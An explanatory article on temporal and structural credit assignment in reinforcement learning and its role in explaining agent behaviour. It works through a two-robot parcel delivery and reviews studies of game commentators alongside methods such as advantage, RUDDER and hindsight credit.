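# Temporal and structural credit assignment in explaining why an agent's action led to an outcome

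## What are temporal and structural credit assignment?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision, or each part of a system, contributed to a result. The term comes from machine learning research, where the only feedback often comes at the end of a long task. If a chess program loses after sixty moves, for example, researchers can't tell from the loss alone which moves were responsible. They divide the problem into temporal credit assignment, which is finding how an action taken at one moment affected the result, and structural credit assignment, which is finding how one part of the system affected it.

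Both problems first came up as obstacles to learning, but they also face a person who wants an explanation. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), a study of professional commentators on the strategy game StarCraft II, claims that a system answering Why questions interactively must solve both.

### A delivery by two robots

Two robots, A and B, have ten steps to deliver a parcel through a locked door. At step 2, A picks up the only key. At step 5, A hands the key to B. At step 8, A turns on the spot, which affects nothing. At step 9, B opens the door, and at step 10, the parcel arrives and the team receives a reward of 1. The robots otherwise follow fixed routes, so neither can retry an action it misses. A user who watched asks why the delivery succeeded.

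Each robot is an agent, meaning a program, robot or person that observes a situation and chooses actions. The state is the situation at a given moment, which here includes where the robots, the key and the parcel are, and whether the door is open. An action changes the state, and the agents may then receive a reward, a number that serves as feedback. In this run the reward is 0 at steps 1 to 9 and 1 at step 10. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so that the same robot in the same state picks up the key nine times in ten. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its states, actions and rewards in order. The outcome is the result the user asks about, here the successful delivery.

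One more quantity, the return, is easy to mistake for credit. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks a reward for every step of delay:

Zₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

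With no discount (γ = 1), the return from every step of the delivery is 1, so picking up the key and turning on the spot have equal returns. With γ = 0.9, the idle turn has a higher return than picking up the key, 0.81 against 0.43, because it happened closer to the reward. The return counts the rewards that came after an action, whether or not the action contributed to them.

Telling the two actions apart requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in this same run if one thing had been different. A structural causal model defines this precisely. It consists of equations that determine each variable from its causes and a noise term, along with a probability distribution over the noise. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the noise at the values it had in the run, set one variable to a new value, and solve the equations again.

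In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) model an agent's run as a series of states, actions and rewards. Each state is determined by the previous state, the previous action and noise; each action by the current state and noise, through the policy; and each reward by the state, the action and noise. The noise stays fixed when the run is recomputed, so the answer concerns this run and not runs in general. If B's gripper drops things one time in ten but held firm in this run, it also holds firm in the recomputed run. Nobody observes the noise directly, so in practice one uses the noise values that fit the record.

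Suppose that at each of the four steps the robot had simply waited instead. The delivery then gives these figures:

| Step | Action | Return from that step, γ = 1 | Return from that step, γ = 0.9 | Final reward had the robot waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A picks up the key | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | A hands the key to B | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 8 | A turns on the spot | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 9 | B opens the door | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

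The delivery fails if any one of the pickup, the handover or the opening of the door is removed, but it still succeeds without the idle turn. The three losses add up to 3, while the team earned only 1, so the test shows which actions were causes but not how to divide the credit among them.

### The two problems

*Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) describes both problems. The temporal problem concerns "how an action taken at a particular time step affects the final outcome". In the paper's example, a player who has won a game of checkers cannot easily tell which moves did most to bring about the win. Some of the moves may even have hurt the player's chances. The structural problem is that of "determining the contributions of a particular agent to a common task". In the paper's example, a robot soccer team wins, and a learning algorithm has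 to judge what one particular player contributed to the win.

Both kinds of credit assignment are difficult because other things also influence the result. Agogino and Tumer point out that if every agent receives the team's score as its own reward, each has difficulty discerning the effect of its own actions, and the difficulty grows with the size of the team. Similarly, when an algorithm credits an action with all the rewards that come after it, that credit includes the effects of later actions, which may have mattered far more. The two problems are similar enough that Agogino and Tumer could recast a single agent's task over many steps as a one-step task for many agents.

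Temporal credit assignment is hard because actions have delayed consequences, and an evaluation generally reflects everything the system has done so far. As Andrew Barto explains, the problem would be simple if the feedback evaluated each action separately.

### Where the terms come from

The question predates both terms. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that each success in a complex task involves "a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky considered the simplest remedy, giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, and concluded that it works only where the decisions are largely independent of one another. The robots' decisions depend on one another, because the key doesn't help the team unless B opens the door with it.

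Minsky's phrase "credit assignment" covers both a move on the board and the choices inside the program that led to it. Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addresses credit assignment over time. The pairing of "temporal" with "structural" also seems to come from that thesis. Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, credits Sutton with both names and adds that Waterman, who had built a program that bet at poker, already drew the distinction in 1970. Anderson had worked with Sutton for years and was well placed to know, but someone else may have used the terms earlier.

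In Anderson's account, Sutton had the learner predict, for each state, the sum of future rewards and use that prediction in place of feedback that had not yet arrived. Barto, Sutton and Anderson had tried this in 1983 on a cart with a pole hinged to it. The controller pushed the cart back and forth and received a signal of −1 when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track, and 0 at all other times. This signal marked the failure but did not identify which push had caused it. Using its predictions, the controller consistently learned to keep the pole up. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, developed the idea into a general class of methods in which the learner compares each prediction with the next one, without having to wait for the final outcome.

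The meaning of "structural" has been less stable. Anderson applied it to the parts of a single learning system. Many parts may contribute to the choice of one chess move, and once the move has been given credit, that credit still has to be divided among them. He was interested in the hidden units of a neural network, which are small computing units between the input and the output. They are hard to judge separately because a change in one layer of the network can enhance, cancel or reverse the effect of a change in another.

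Later writers differ on what structural credit assignment covers. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, assigns structural credit to the component structures, or internal decisions, behind an action. Agogino and Tumer assign it to whole agents. Pignatelli and colleagues use "structural" only for the individual parameters of a neural network and treat credit among several agents as a separate subject. A University of Wisconsin web page, *Reinforcement Learning*, has the broadest wording, "any particular node or system element".

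The same page contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer after every action and the error of each node is also available. This description slightly oversimplifies structural credit assignment, because the teacher usually knows what the network's output should have been but not what a hidden unit should have done. Anderson therefore counts back-propagation, the standard method for computing the errors of hidden units, as a way of solving the structural problem.

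The broad usage is the most convenient for explanation. An element is any part of the system that can receive credit, such as an agent in a team, an input feature, a component of the reward, or a part of a neural network. Which elements to use depends on who is asking. A warehouse manager may be satisfied to know that the outcome depended on robot A picking up the key. An engineer may want to know whether A's camera or its route planner was responsible for the pickup, in which case the camera and the planner are the elements.

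### Credit for learning and credit for explaining

In their survey of the research literature, Pignatelli and colleagues collected six descriptions of credit assignment. They found that all six address the same informal question, how much past actions contributed to an outcome, but that the mathematical nature of credit is poorly defined. How credit should be defined depends largely on what it will be used for.

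A learner improves its policy over many runs, so the credit it gives an action in any single run can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out. For example, a simple learning rule makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, so after the successful delivery it makes A's idle turn at step 8 more likely too. This does no lasting harm, because in other runs A does something else at step 8, the delivery succeeds just as often, and the rule makes those alternatives more likely by the same amount.

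Standard learning methods rely on this tolerance. Li and colleagues restate the well-known result that subtracting a baseline from the return doesn't change the average policy update, as long as the baseline depends only on the state. With baselines of 0, 1 and 5, the idle turn gets credits of 1, 0 and −4. Over many runs, the learner moves in the same direction with any of these baselines, although a good baseline reduces the noise. But for the user who asked about this one delivery, the three credits are different answers, and only 0 is right.

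An explainer has a single run to account for and no later runs to correct a mistake. Li and colleagues compare this to how chess masters review a game, returning to the key positions and working out what other moves would have led to. They also built a small task in which the two kinds of credit differ. The agent's first action takes it down one of two branches. On the "Skill" branch, one final action always earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. On the "Luck" branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the final action.

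An agent that chooses at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so comparing averages gives the first action the same credit in both cases. But a user asking about two successful runs should be told that the agent made the right final choice in the Skill run and that the random draw was favorable in the Luck run. Of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, only their own, which uses counterfactuals within the observed run, gave the first action more credit on the Skill branch than on the Luck branch. They designed the task to expose this difference, so its results are little evidence of how often the difference matters elsewhere. Averages do not always mislead, though. The advantage, the usual average-based measure, compares an action's expected return with the expected return from the state, and it correctly gave the last action on the Luck branch no credit.

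Credit calculated for single runs can still be used to train an agent. Li and colleagues use theirs as a training signal and prove that this does not change the best policy. But an average over runs cannot show what happened in any one of them, because many different sets of runs produce the same average.

A user who asks why the parcel arrived in this run needs an answer that names both a robot and a step, such as "Because A picked up the key at step 2." Had A waited at that step, B would have arrived at a locked door without a key. "Because of step 2" doesn't separate A's pickup from what B was doing at the time, which was only driving along its route. "Because of robot A" doesn't separate the pickup and the handover from A's idle turn, which contributed nothing. A fuller answer would add that A handed over the key at step 5 and B opened the door at step 9. Explanations of failure need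 the same detail. If B had dropped the key down a drain at step 7, the explanation would need to name both B and step 7.

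## Why would a Why question require solving both?

Answering "Because A picked up the key at step 2" requires separating that pickup from everything else the two robots did. Dodge and colleagues state this as a general requirement for software that explains agents to users, writing that "supporting Why questions requires solving both a temporal credit assignment problem" and a structural one. They make the claim in a single sentence while discussing their results, and their study doesn't test it. They cite Agogino and Tumer for the two problems, but that paper is about training agents rather than answering users, so it supports the definitions of the problems but not the claim that Why questions require solving both.

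### The argument behind the claim

The reasoning is easy to reconstruct from the rest of their discussion and from StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight for territory in real time. It goes roughly like this:

1. A Why answer connects two points in time, such as the pickup at step 2 and the delivery at step 10.
2. Many actions come before the outcome, and some of them had nothing to do with it.
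3. Many elements act at the same moment. A StarCraft II player commands workers, soldiers and buildings all at once.
4. So a correct answer has to pick out both the moment and the element that mattered.

Dodge and colleagues state the premise about time when they write that Why questions take extra effort "because they require connecting two time slices". The premises about many actions and many elements clearly hold in StarCraft II, but not everywhere. A spam filter that labels one message makes a single decision, so only the structural problem remains, such as which words in the message tipped the decision. If a robot works alone and its owner only wants to know which of its moves mattered, only the temporal problem remains. Users can also settle part of the problem by naming the element in their question, as when they ask what robot B contributed.

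The claim also depends on what counts as solving the two problems. If solving them means measuring the effect of every action and every element, users rarely need that much. The answer about robot A is correct because the delivery fails without the pickup, and nobody has to divide the credit to see that. If solving them only means finding a moment and an element that made a difference, the claim is much easier to accept, at least for questions about outcomes. A system could guess one such answer correctly, but it couldn't do so reliably.

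### Ten games of commentary

The study examined how experts explain a game to people who can't interrupt with questions. Dodge and colleagues randomly picked one game from each of ten matches played at top professional tournaments in 2016 and 2017. Each game had two commentators, with 16 different people in all. After removing jokes and other irrelevant remarks, the researchers had 1,024 explanations, and they labelled each one with the question it implicitly answered.

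Dodge and colleagues took most of their question types from Lim and Dey and added one for judgements of how good an action was. Lim and Dey had studied what people want to know about context-aware programs, which act on what they sense of a user's situation.

| Question answered | What the commentator explained | Explanations | Share of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | What the player did, or the state of the game | 595 | 58% |
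| What-could-happen | What the player could have done, or what will happen | 376 | 37% |
| How-to | Rules, tips and high-level strategy | 233 | 23% |
| How good or bad was that action? | The quality of a player's action | 112 | 11% |
| Why-did | Why the player took an action | 27 | 2.6% |
| Why-didn't | Why the player did not take an action | 6 | 0.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one explanation could answer several questions. All ten pairs of commentators divided their explanations in much the same way.

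To check the labels, two researchers independently coded 34% of the explanations, then split up the rest. They reached 80% agreement on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both gave divided by the number either gave. This is reassuring for the common types but is weak evidence for the Why labels. If the 27 Why answers were spread evenly, both researchers coded about nine of them, and they could have disagreed about all nine and still reached 80% overall. But even if the true number were three times as high, Why would account for only 8% of the explanations, far less than What.

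One of the 27 connects past scouting to future building. A commentator said that "after seeing the first phoenix", a flying unit, and then confirming another, the player Snute "is going to invest in a couple spore crawlers", which are air defences.

Nobody in the audience had asked about the spore crawlers, and the researchers did not check whether the commentators' answers were correct. The counts therefore show only which explanations experts choose to give. To test whether a correct Why answer requires finding the responsible moment and element, researchers would have to build explanation systems with and without a way of finding them, and compare how often each gave the right answer.

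### What the commentators did instead

Dodge and colleagues suggest that the commentators had found a "satisficing" substitute for Why, good enough for the time available. The commentators described what was happening and what could happen next. One said of a player that "if he gets warning of this he'll be able to get back" behind his wall. This takes some prediction, but the commentator doesn't have to relate that prediction to anything in the past.

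The same approach would work for much of the robots' delivery. At step 8, "B has the key and could open the door next" gives a viewer most of what they need to follow the run. But a viewer who heard only this would not learn that the delivery depended on robot A's pickup.

Commentators also used general rules as a substitute. One explained that with four enemy units on the far side of the map, "you need to produce more zerglings" (cheap fighting units), and therefore fewer drones (workers). This also gave the audience a reason why the player Iasonu wasn't making more drones. Such an answer takes little effort because it relates the present to a rule the commentator already knows. But as with averages, the rule may be wrong for this game. Iasonu might have stopped making drones because he had run short of resources.

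Comments that judged an action could also give a reason for it. One commentator praised a manoeuvre by the player Jjakji and added that "he knows he can't fight Neeb front on right now". The audience therefore heard more about the players' reasons than the count of 27 suggests.

### Why there were so few Why answers

Dodge and colleagues were surprised that Why answers were so rare, because Lim and Dey had found that Why was the explanation people asked for most. About 48 of Lim and Dey's 250 participants (19%) wanted a Why explanation, while 27 of the 1,024 explanations (about 3%) were Why answers.

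These percentages aren't comparable, because one is a share of people and the other a share of utterances. If every viewer of a game asked 100 questions and one of them was a Why question, 100% of viewers would have asked Why, but only 1% of the questions would be Why questions. Comparing ranks is safer. Why ranked first among the requests in Lim and Dey's study and fifth among the six types that the commentators supplied. The contrast is still striking, although it is between what people request from a program and what a speaker volunteers to an audience that can't reply.

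Dodge and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the audience may not have needed Why answers. The recordings were available only on demand, on websites that casual viewers may not know about, so the viewers were probably well informed. Such viewers would have had little to ask about if the players did what was expected. If so, an explanation system would need more Why answers for novices and for agents that often do something surprising.

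The other possibility is that the audience wanted Why answers but the commentators didn't have time to give them. While a commentator explains how an earlier decision led to the present, the game moves on, and commentators often interrupted themselves and their partners to keep up. One pair was so occupied with a fight at one base that they missed a second fight, in which a player lost another base. When they noticed, they had to work out what must have happened. The commentators also seldom used displays of past events, such as the units each player had lost. They opened one only 13 times in ten games, and 10 of those were shortly after a fight had ended. These displays show totals, which help viewers see who is ahead but not which decision gave that player the lead.

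In *Wait, But Why?*, Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations with 111 people who play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Everyone watched the same ten minutes of a tournament broadcast, with commentary. One group saw only the broadcast. The other two groups also had a map where markers appeared for 12 events, and clicking a marker opened a short text. For one group the texts summarized what had happened, and for the other they explained why. Afterwards the participants rated their mental effort and answered seven questions about the game.

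| Text shown beside the broadcast | Average length of a text | Correct answers out of 7 | Mental effort on a 9-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| What | 22 words | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Why | 75 words | 4.64 | 6.20 |

Two of the differences were statistically significant. Compared with the group without texts, the What group remembered more and the Why group reported more effort. Robertson and colleagues conclude that informed viewers benefit from explanations but Why answers demand too much attention during a live game.

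The first half of this conclusion is well supported and counts against the idea that experts have no use for further explanation. The second half is weaker. The Why group did not differ significantly from the What group in memory or effort. The Why texts were also more than three times as long, which the researchers acknowledge probably added to the effort. The quiz contained only What questions, such as which player landed the first attack, so viewers who understood the causes better could not show it.

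The experiment also did not show whether commentators could produce good Why answers live, because three expert players wrote the Why texts using a replay viewer that let them move freely through the recorded game. For each event, the researchers kept the text that had most in common with the other two. This is a sensible way to choose, but it measures agreement among experts, and nobody reran the game with one action changed to see whether the stated cause had made a difference.

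People seem to limit their attention to Why even without a live audience. In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues added two groups to the original study: experienced players who examined replays, and commentators and a professional player who tried to make sense of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Finding information in such a fast and crowded game took a lot of effort, and people coped partly by concentrating on What more than on Why. This fits an explanation based on effort better than one based on lack of interest.

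When the pace is slower, Why answers appear to be worth the effort. Robertson and colleagues report that in an experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), people who received Why explanations while learning how a system worked predicted its output better, understood it better and trusted it more than people who received other explanations or none. Dodge and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that Why-not explanations take even more mental effort to understand than Why explanations. This may be one reason the commentators gave only six Why-not explanations.

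Penney and colleagues point out, however, that the systems in that experiment were decision trees. A decision tree puts its inputs through a series of tests to reach an output, so a Why answer only has to list the tests that led there. There is a structural problem, because some inputs mattered and others did not, but there is no temporal problem, because there is no sequence of actions. Some of the best evidence that Why answers help users therefore comes from systems that pose only the structural problem.

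### Reasons for a choice and causes of an outcome

The claim is also questionable for agents that do act over time, because a Why question can be about a choice or an outcome. The commentator who mentioned the phoenixes was giving Snute's reason for building air defences. That answer is correct if Snute knew about the phoenixes and built the defences because of them, even if the defences never fired.

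In another Why answer, the commentator said that something earlier had "allowed Dark to hold onto that 4th base", and that this in turn let the player Dark produce ultralisks, a heavy combat unit. Checking this answer requires knowing whether Dark would otherwise have lost the base. Dodge and colleagues gave both answers the same label, but only this one assigns credit for a result.

The commentators' screens showed the whole map, while each player could see only the areas near their own units. The commentators switched to a single player's view 36 times, 29 of them to assess what that player's scouts had found. That view let them see what the player knew when making a decision, which is essential for explaining the choice but doesn't show whether it affected the result.

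In the run where B drops the key down a drain, the explanation of the outcome differs from the one in the successful run, but the answer to why A picked up the key is the same. A was trying to get the parcel through a locked door and believed that the key would open it.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) puts both kinds of question on one causal diagram, adapted from a psychological model of how people explain behaviour. What an agent perceives affects its disposition, meaning its temporary internal motivations, such as a response to crossing a safety threshold. The disposition affects the agent's goal, which leads to an action. An outcome can come from that action or from events outside the agent's control, such as a slipping wheel.

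Explaining a choice means working back from the action to the goal and the perception. Explaining an outcome also requires linking the action to the result and ruling out the slipping wheel as the cause. People often shorten the chain. In an example from Dazeley and colleagues, someone who trips, reaches out and scratches a hand may say only that they tripped. The diagram is a proposal for organizing research, not an experimental result, but it shows clearly where credit for an outcome is involved.

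### Answering from beliefs, goals and preferences

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows that a program can explain a choice without tracing any outcome. A programmer gives a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent explicit goals, several plans for reaching them and conditions for using each plan. The agent then chooses a plan based on its beliefs and preferences.

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get decent coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there. Or it can buy good coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. When a user asks why it fetched its own card, the algorithm gives six factors:

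- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

None of the six depends on whether the agent got its coffee. The algorithm finds them by going through the agent's plans and checking which conditions held and which alternatives were available at the time.

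A more specific question gets a shorter answer. If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the only remaining factors are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The algorithm drops whatever would explain both alternatives equally well, such as the desire for kitchen coffee. It also drops the conditions that made earlier actions possible, on the assumption that nothing before this action surprised the user. In effect, the user has already picked the moment to explain, so the algorithm doesn't have to find it.

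We can call this structural credit assignment if we treat the choice as the outcome and the beliefs, desires and preferences as the elements. The structural problem is then easy, because a person wrote the agent's plans and the algorithm can read the relevant factors from them. The temporal problem doesn't come up.

The benefit of such answers to users is less certain. In an experiment, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and that these led to more trust and a greater sense of understanding. But explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse.

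Most learned agents have no written list of goals. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) deals with agents whose program and reward function are hidden, so an observer can only study their behaviour. The observer describes each state with a few simple statements that the user can understand, then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and how often each next state follows. The resulting network of states and probabilities is a policy graph.

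Earlier policy graphs could answer some Why questions, but only in terms of features of the current state or immediate results. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the user propose a desire the agent might have, such as delivering soup. Their method then calculates how strongly the agent appears to intend to fulfill that desire at any moment, and explains an action by how it furthers or hinders the desire.

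This brings back a form of temporal credit, because saying that an action furthers the delivery of soup is a claim about its effect on a later result. That effect is an expectation estimated from many observations, so the answer can be correct even if the soup was spilled in this run. The user's guess about the agent's desires could also be wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this risk and provide measures of how well a proposed desire fits the observed behaviour.

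### Preferences as stored credit

A programmer specified the coffee agent's preference for its own card, but a learned agent gets its preferences from training. The original claim could therefore be defended by arguing that a learned preference is itself a stored estimate of credit. In reinforcement learning, as Dazeley and colleagues describe it, an agent attributes each reward to the actions it took, which makes it more or less likely to choose them again.

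Many learned agents keep the result as a number, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. When the agent isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest number. If robot A had learned this way, "A picked up the key because it preferred to" would mean A's estimate was higher for picking up the key than for waiting. A would have that estimate only because of temporal credit assignment over many training runs.

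Someone explaining the choice doesn't have to solve the problem again, even though the reply is right about where the preference comes from. Suppose that at step 8, A's stored estimates are 0.82 for turning on the spot and 0.80 for waiting. Both actions actually lead to the same delivery and have a return of 0.81, with the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. A's real reason for turning was that its estimate for turning was slightly higher. An engineer can read the estimates directly from the stored numbers and explain the choice by reporting them accurately, even though they are mistaken and the turn contributed nothing to the delivery.

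Some agents do not store separate estimates of what to expect from each action. Their policy is a neural network that turns a state directly into a probability for each action. Training still shapes those probabilities according to credit, but an explainer can examine which features of the state affected the choice, which is a structural question, without reconstructing the training.

Judging whether the choice was a good one, if the user asks, requires credit assignment. The stored estimates aren't enough, because they may be wrong, and even correct ones are averages. Answering the user requires finding out what the action did in this case and, in a team, separating its effect from the effects of what the other agents were doing.

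Dodge and colleagues illustrate this situation with an imagined user, Jake, who is an expert in his own field but not in AI and has to decide whether to use an agent. He wants to know whether it makes its decisions "for the right reasons" or just makes lucky guesses. A lucky guess is a choice made for a bad reason that turns out well, so Jake needs to know both why the agent made its choice and what caused the result. The claim that a Why question requires solving both problems is therefore largely right for Jake, but too strong for someone who only wants to know what a robot was trying to do.

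## How is the effect of an action taken at one moment measured?

Researchers have proposed many measures of how much an action influenced a later outcome. To compare them, Pignatelli and colleagues write each one as a function, which they call an assignment:

K(context, action, goal) = influence

The context is the information the calculation uses. For the robots' delivery, the context could be the state at step 2, the action could be picking up the key, and the goal could be the parcel's arrival. The influence is usually a single number.

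For explanation, the choice of context matters most. If the context holds only the state at step 2, the number can only measure what tends to follow a pickup in that state. If it also holds the rest of the record, the number can reflect what happened in this run. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, averages over many runs are fairly easy to learn but capture only associations between actions and outcomes, while causal influence is more reliable but much harder to learn from experience.

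### Action value and advantage

The simplest measure is the action value, q(s, a), the average return after taking action a in state s. The state value, v(s), is the average return when the policy chooses the action. The difference between them is the advantage:

advantage = q(s, a) − v(s)

Suppose robot A picks up the key nine times in ten and otherwise waits, and nothing else can go wrong. Without discounting, the pickup has an action value of 1 and waiting has an action value of 0. The state value is therefore 0.9, which gives the pickup an advantage of 0.1 and waiting an advantage of −0.9. At step 8, the delivery succeeds whether A turns on the spot or waits. Both actions and the state have a value of 1, so the turn has an advantage of 0, even though its action value is the same as the pickup's.

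Pignatelli and colleagues use a small example to show that an optimal action may deserve no credit. An agent makes a series of choices between two actions, and the first choice alone decides whether it ends up at a square worth 1 or one worth 0. If the agent chooses at random, the starting state has a value of 0.5 and the right first action has a value of 1, so that action's advantage is 0.5. Every later action on the winning branch also has a value of 1, but so does its alternative, so its advantage is 0. These later actions are all optimal, but they deserve no credit because any other action would have earned just as much.

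One drawback of using the advantage to explain outcomes is that it depends on how the agent usually behaves, so actions the agent takes reliably get little credit. If robot A always picked up the key, the state value would be 1 and the advantage of picking it up would be 0, even though the delivery would still fail without the pickup.

Li and colleagues make the comparison explicit by replacing actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy, which can be the agent's own policy, another fixed policy or a random choice. The pickup is worth 0.5 more than average when the baseline waits half the time at step 2. An explanation system that reports such a number should therefore also report the baseline.

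### Discounting favours recent actions

In the delivery example, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the idle turn nearly twice the return of the key pickup (0.9² = 0.81 against 0.9⁸ = 0.43), only because the turn came later. In long tasks, even a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward that comes 1,000 steps after an action to about 0.00004 of its value.

Eligibility traces are a second way that some algorithms favour recent actions. The algorithm keeps a weight for each pair of state and action, raises it when the agent takes that action in that state, and then lets it decay. When an unexpected reward arrives, the algorithm adjusts its estimates for recent actions the most. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, call time a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but a rule of thumb that learning could improve on.

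The rule works best for a competent agent, because it takes the key more or less straight to the door. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that early in training, the agent may pick up the key and then take hundreds of useless steps before it happens to reach the goal. Methods based on closeness in time then give those steps more credit than the pickup.

With enough runs, a learner can correct this. The advantage of turning is still 0, because waiting has the same discounted value. The pickup's discounted advantage is 0.04, down from 0.1 but still larger than the turn's. Discounting makes the effects of early actions look smaller, but it doesn't give credit to an irrelevant action once the averages are accurate.

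Accurate averages can take a lot of data, though. Suppose unrelated accidents ruin half of all deliveries. To estimate the difference between turning and waiting with a standard error of 0.025, a learner would need about 800 runs with each action, but a user who asks about one delivery has only one run.

An accurate average can also be wrong for that run. Suppose B instead has to choose between two corridors. A trolley blocks one of them, each equally often, and B can't see which, so it picks at random. Both choices succeed half the time, so neither has an advantage. In this run, B went left and the trolley was on the right. The delivery would have failed if B had gone right, so the choice decided the outcome even though neither corridor is better on average.

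Averages can still help to account for a single run. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) treats the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return, and splits the return into a part caused by the agent and a part outside its control. In its opening example, two people choose lottery numbers and one of them wins. The winner's choice was no better than the loser's, so the difference is luck. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the split is:

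return = value of the first state + sum of the advantages + sum of the luck terms

Each luck term is the value of the state that actually followed an action, minus the average value of the states that could have followed. In the corridor run, the return of 1 is the sum of the initial value of 0.5, an advantage of 0 for going left, and 0.5 for the luck of finding the way clear. This is a fair judgement of B, which couldn't have known the way was clear, but the user can't learn from it that going right would have failed.

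### Return decomposition

Several methods try to assign credit without relying on closeness in time. One approach is to spread the final return over the steps that produced it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect the records of finished runs.
2. Train a neural network with a memory to predict the final return at every step, using only the record up to that step.
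3. Give each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction.
4. Train the agent on the new rewards in place of the original ones.

If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the credit for that step is:

cₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

For the delivery, the network would predict 0.9 at the start and 1 from the pickup onward. The pickup gets a credit of 0.1 and the idle turn gets 0, however far either is from the reward. The handover and the opening of the door also get 0, because the prediction already accounted for them. The remaining 0.9 goes to the first step, which has no earlier prediction to subtract. This doesn't harm learning, but it would be a misleading explanation, because nothing that happened at step 1 had an effect of 0.9.

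The network could also predict success from the open door at step 9 alone, without using the earlier pickup that made opening the door possible. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They address it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that it can't infer the effects of earlier actions from the latest state.

The RUDDER paper tested its method on a task where the correct credit is known. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points immediately but gains 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing more. After the second move, the agent moves at random regardless of which actions it chooses. RUDDER learned the right opening much faster than the methods it was compared with. In other tasks of this kind, its lead grew exponentially with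 the length of the delay.

RUDDER's results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. It learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 and reached a higher final score on 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the new rewards went to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network has trouble with very long runs and that the method can introduce spurious rewards.

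Better learning is only indirect evidence that the credit is right. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards around within a run doesn't change the best policies if the total stays the same and there is no discounting. A poor redistribution may slow learning, but even one that gives the idle turn the whole reward in every successful run preserves the best policies.

RUDDER mainly estimates what usually follows. Its predictions change as a run unfolds, but each is an average over runs that looked similar up to that point. In the corridor run, the prediction would rise from 0.5 to 1 once B found the way clear, so the step would get a credit of 0.5. That credit would not show whether B had chosen well or been lucky.

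### Hindsight credit

Another approach starts from the outcome and looks back. Harutyunyan and colleagues ask how likely it is that the agent took an action, given what happened later. They call this probability h and compare it with the policy's ordinary probability of taking the action, π:

relevance = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio also equals the probability of the outcome after the action divided by the outcome's probability in general. A ratio of 1 means the action was irrelevant to the outcome. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made it less likely.

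To estimate h, a program trains a classifier on many recorded runs to predict which action the agent took, given the state and what happened later. If A turns on the spot in half of all runs, it also turns in half of the successful ones, so the ratio is 1. A picks up the key in 90% of all runs but in every successful one, so the ratio is 1.11. The number of steps before the reward doesn't affect the ratio.

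When the outcome is the return, Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the ratio over to calculate an action's share of the return:

credit = (1 − π / h) × return

The pickup gets a credit of (1 − 0.9/1) × 1 = 0.1, the same as its advantage. The two match because, under certain conditions, the average of this credit over all runs that contain the action equals the advantage.

The formula is awkward for explaining failures. If a failed delivery has a return of 0, every action in it gets a credit of 0, including the wait that caused the failure. An explainer would have to use the ratio alone or score a failure as −1. With a score of −1, waiting at step 2 gets a credit of −0.9.

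Hindsight methods can also assign credit to actions the agent did not take. In an example from Harutyunyan and colleagues, an agent reaches its destination by a long detour, although another action would have led there directly. The agent takes the direct action more often in runs that reach the destination than in its runs overall, so that action gets more credit for the result than the detour does. This helps with learning and could also help answer a Why-not question.

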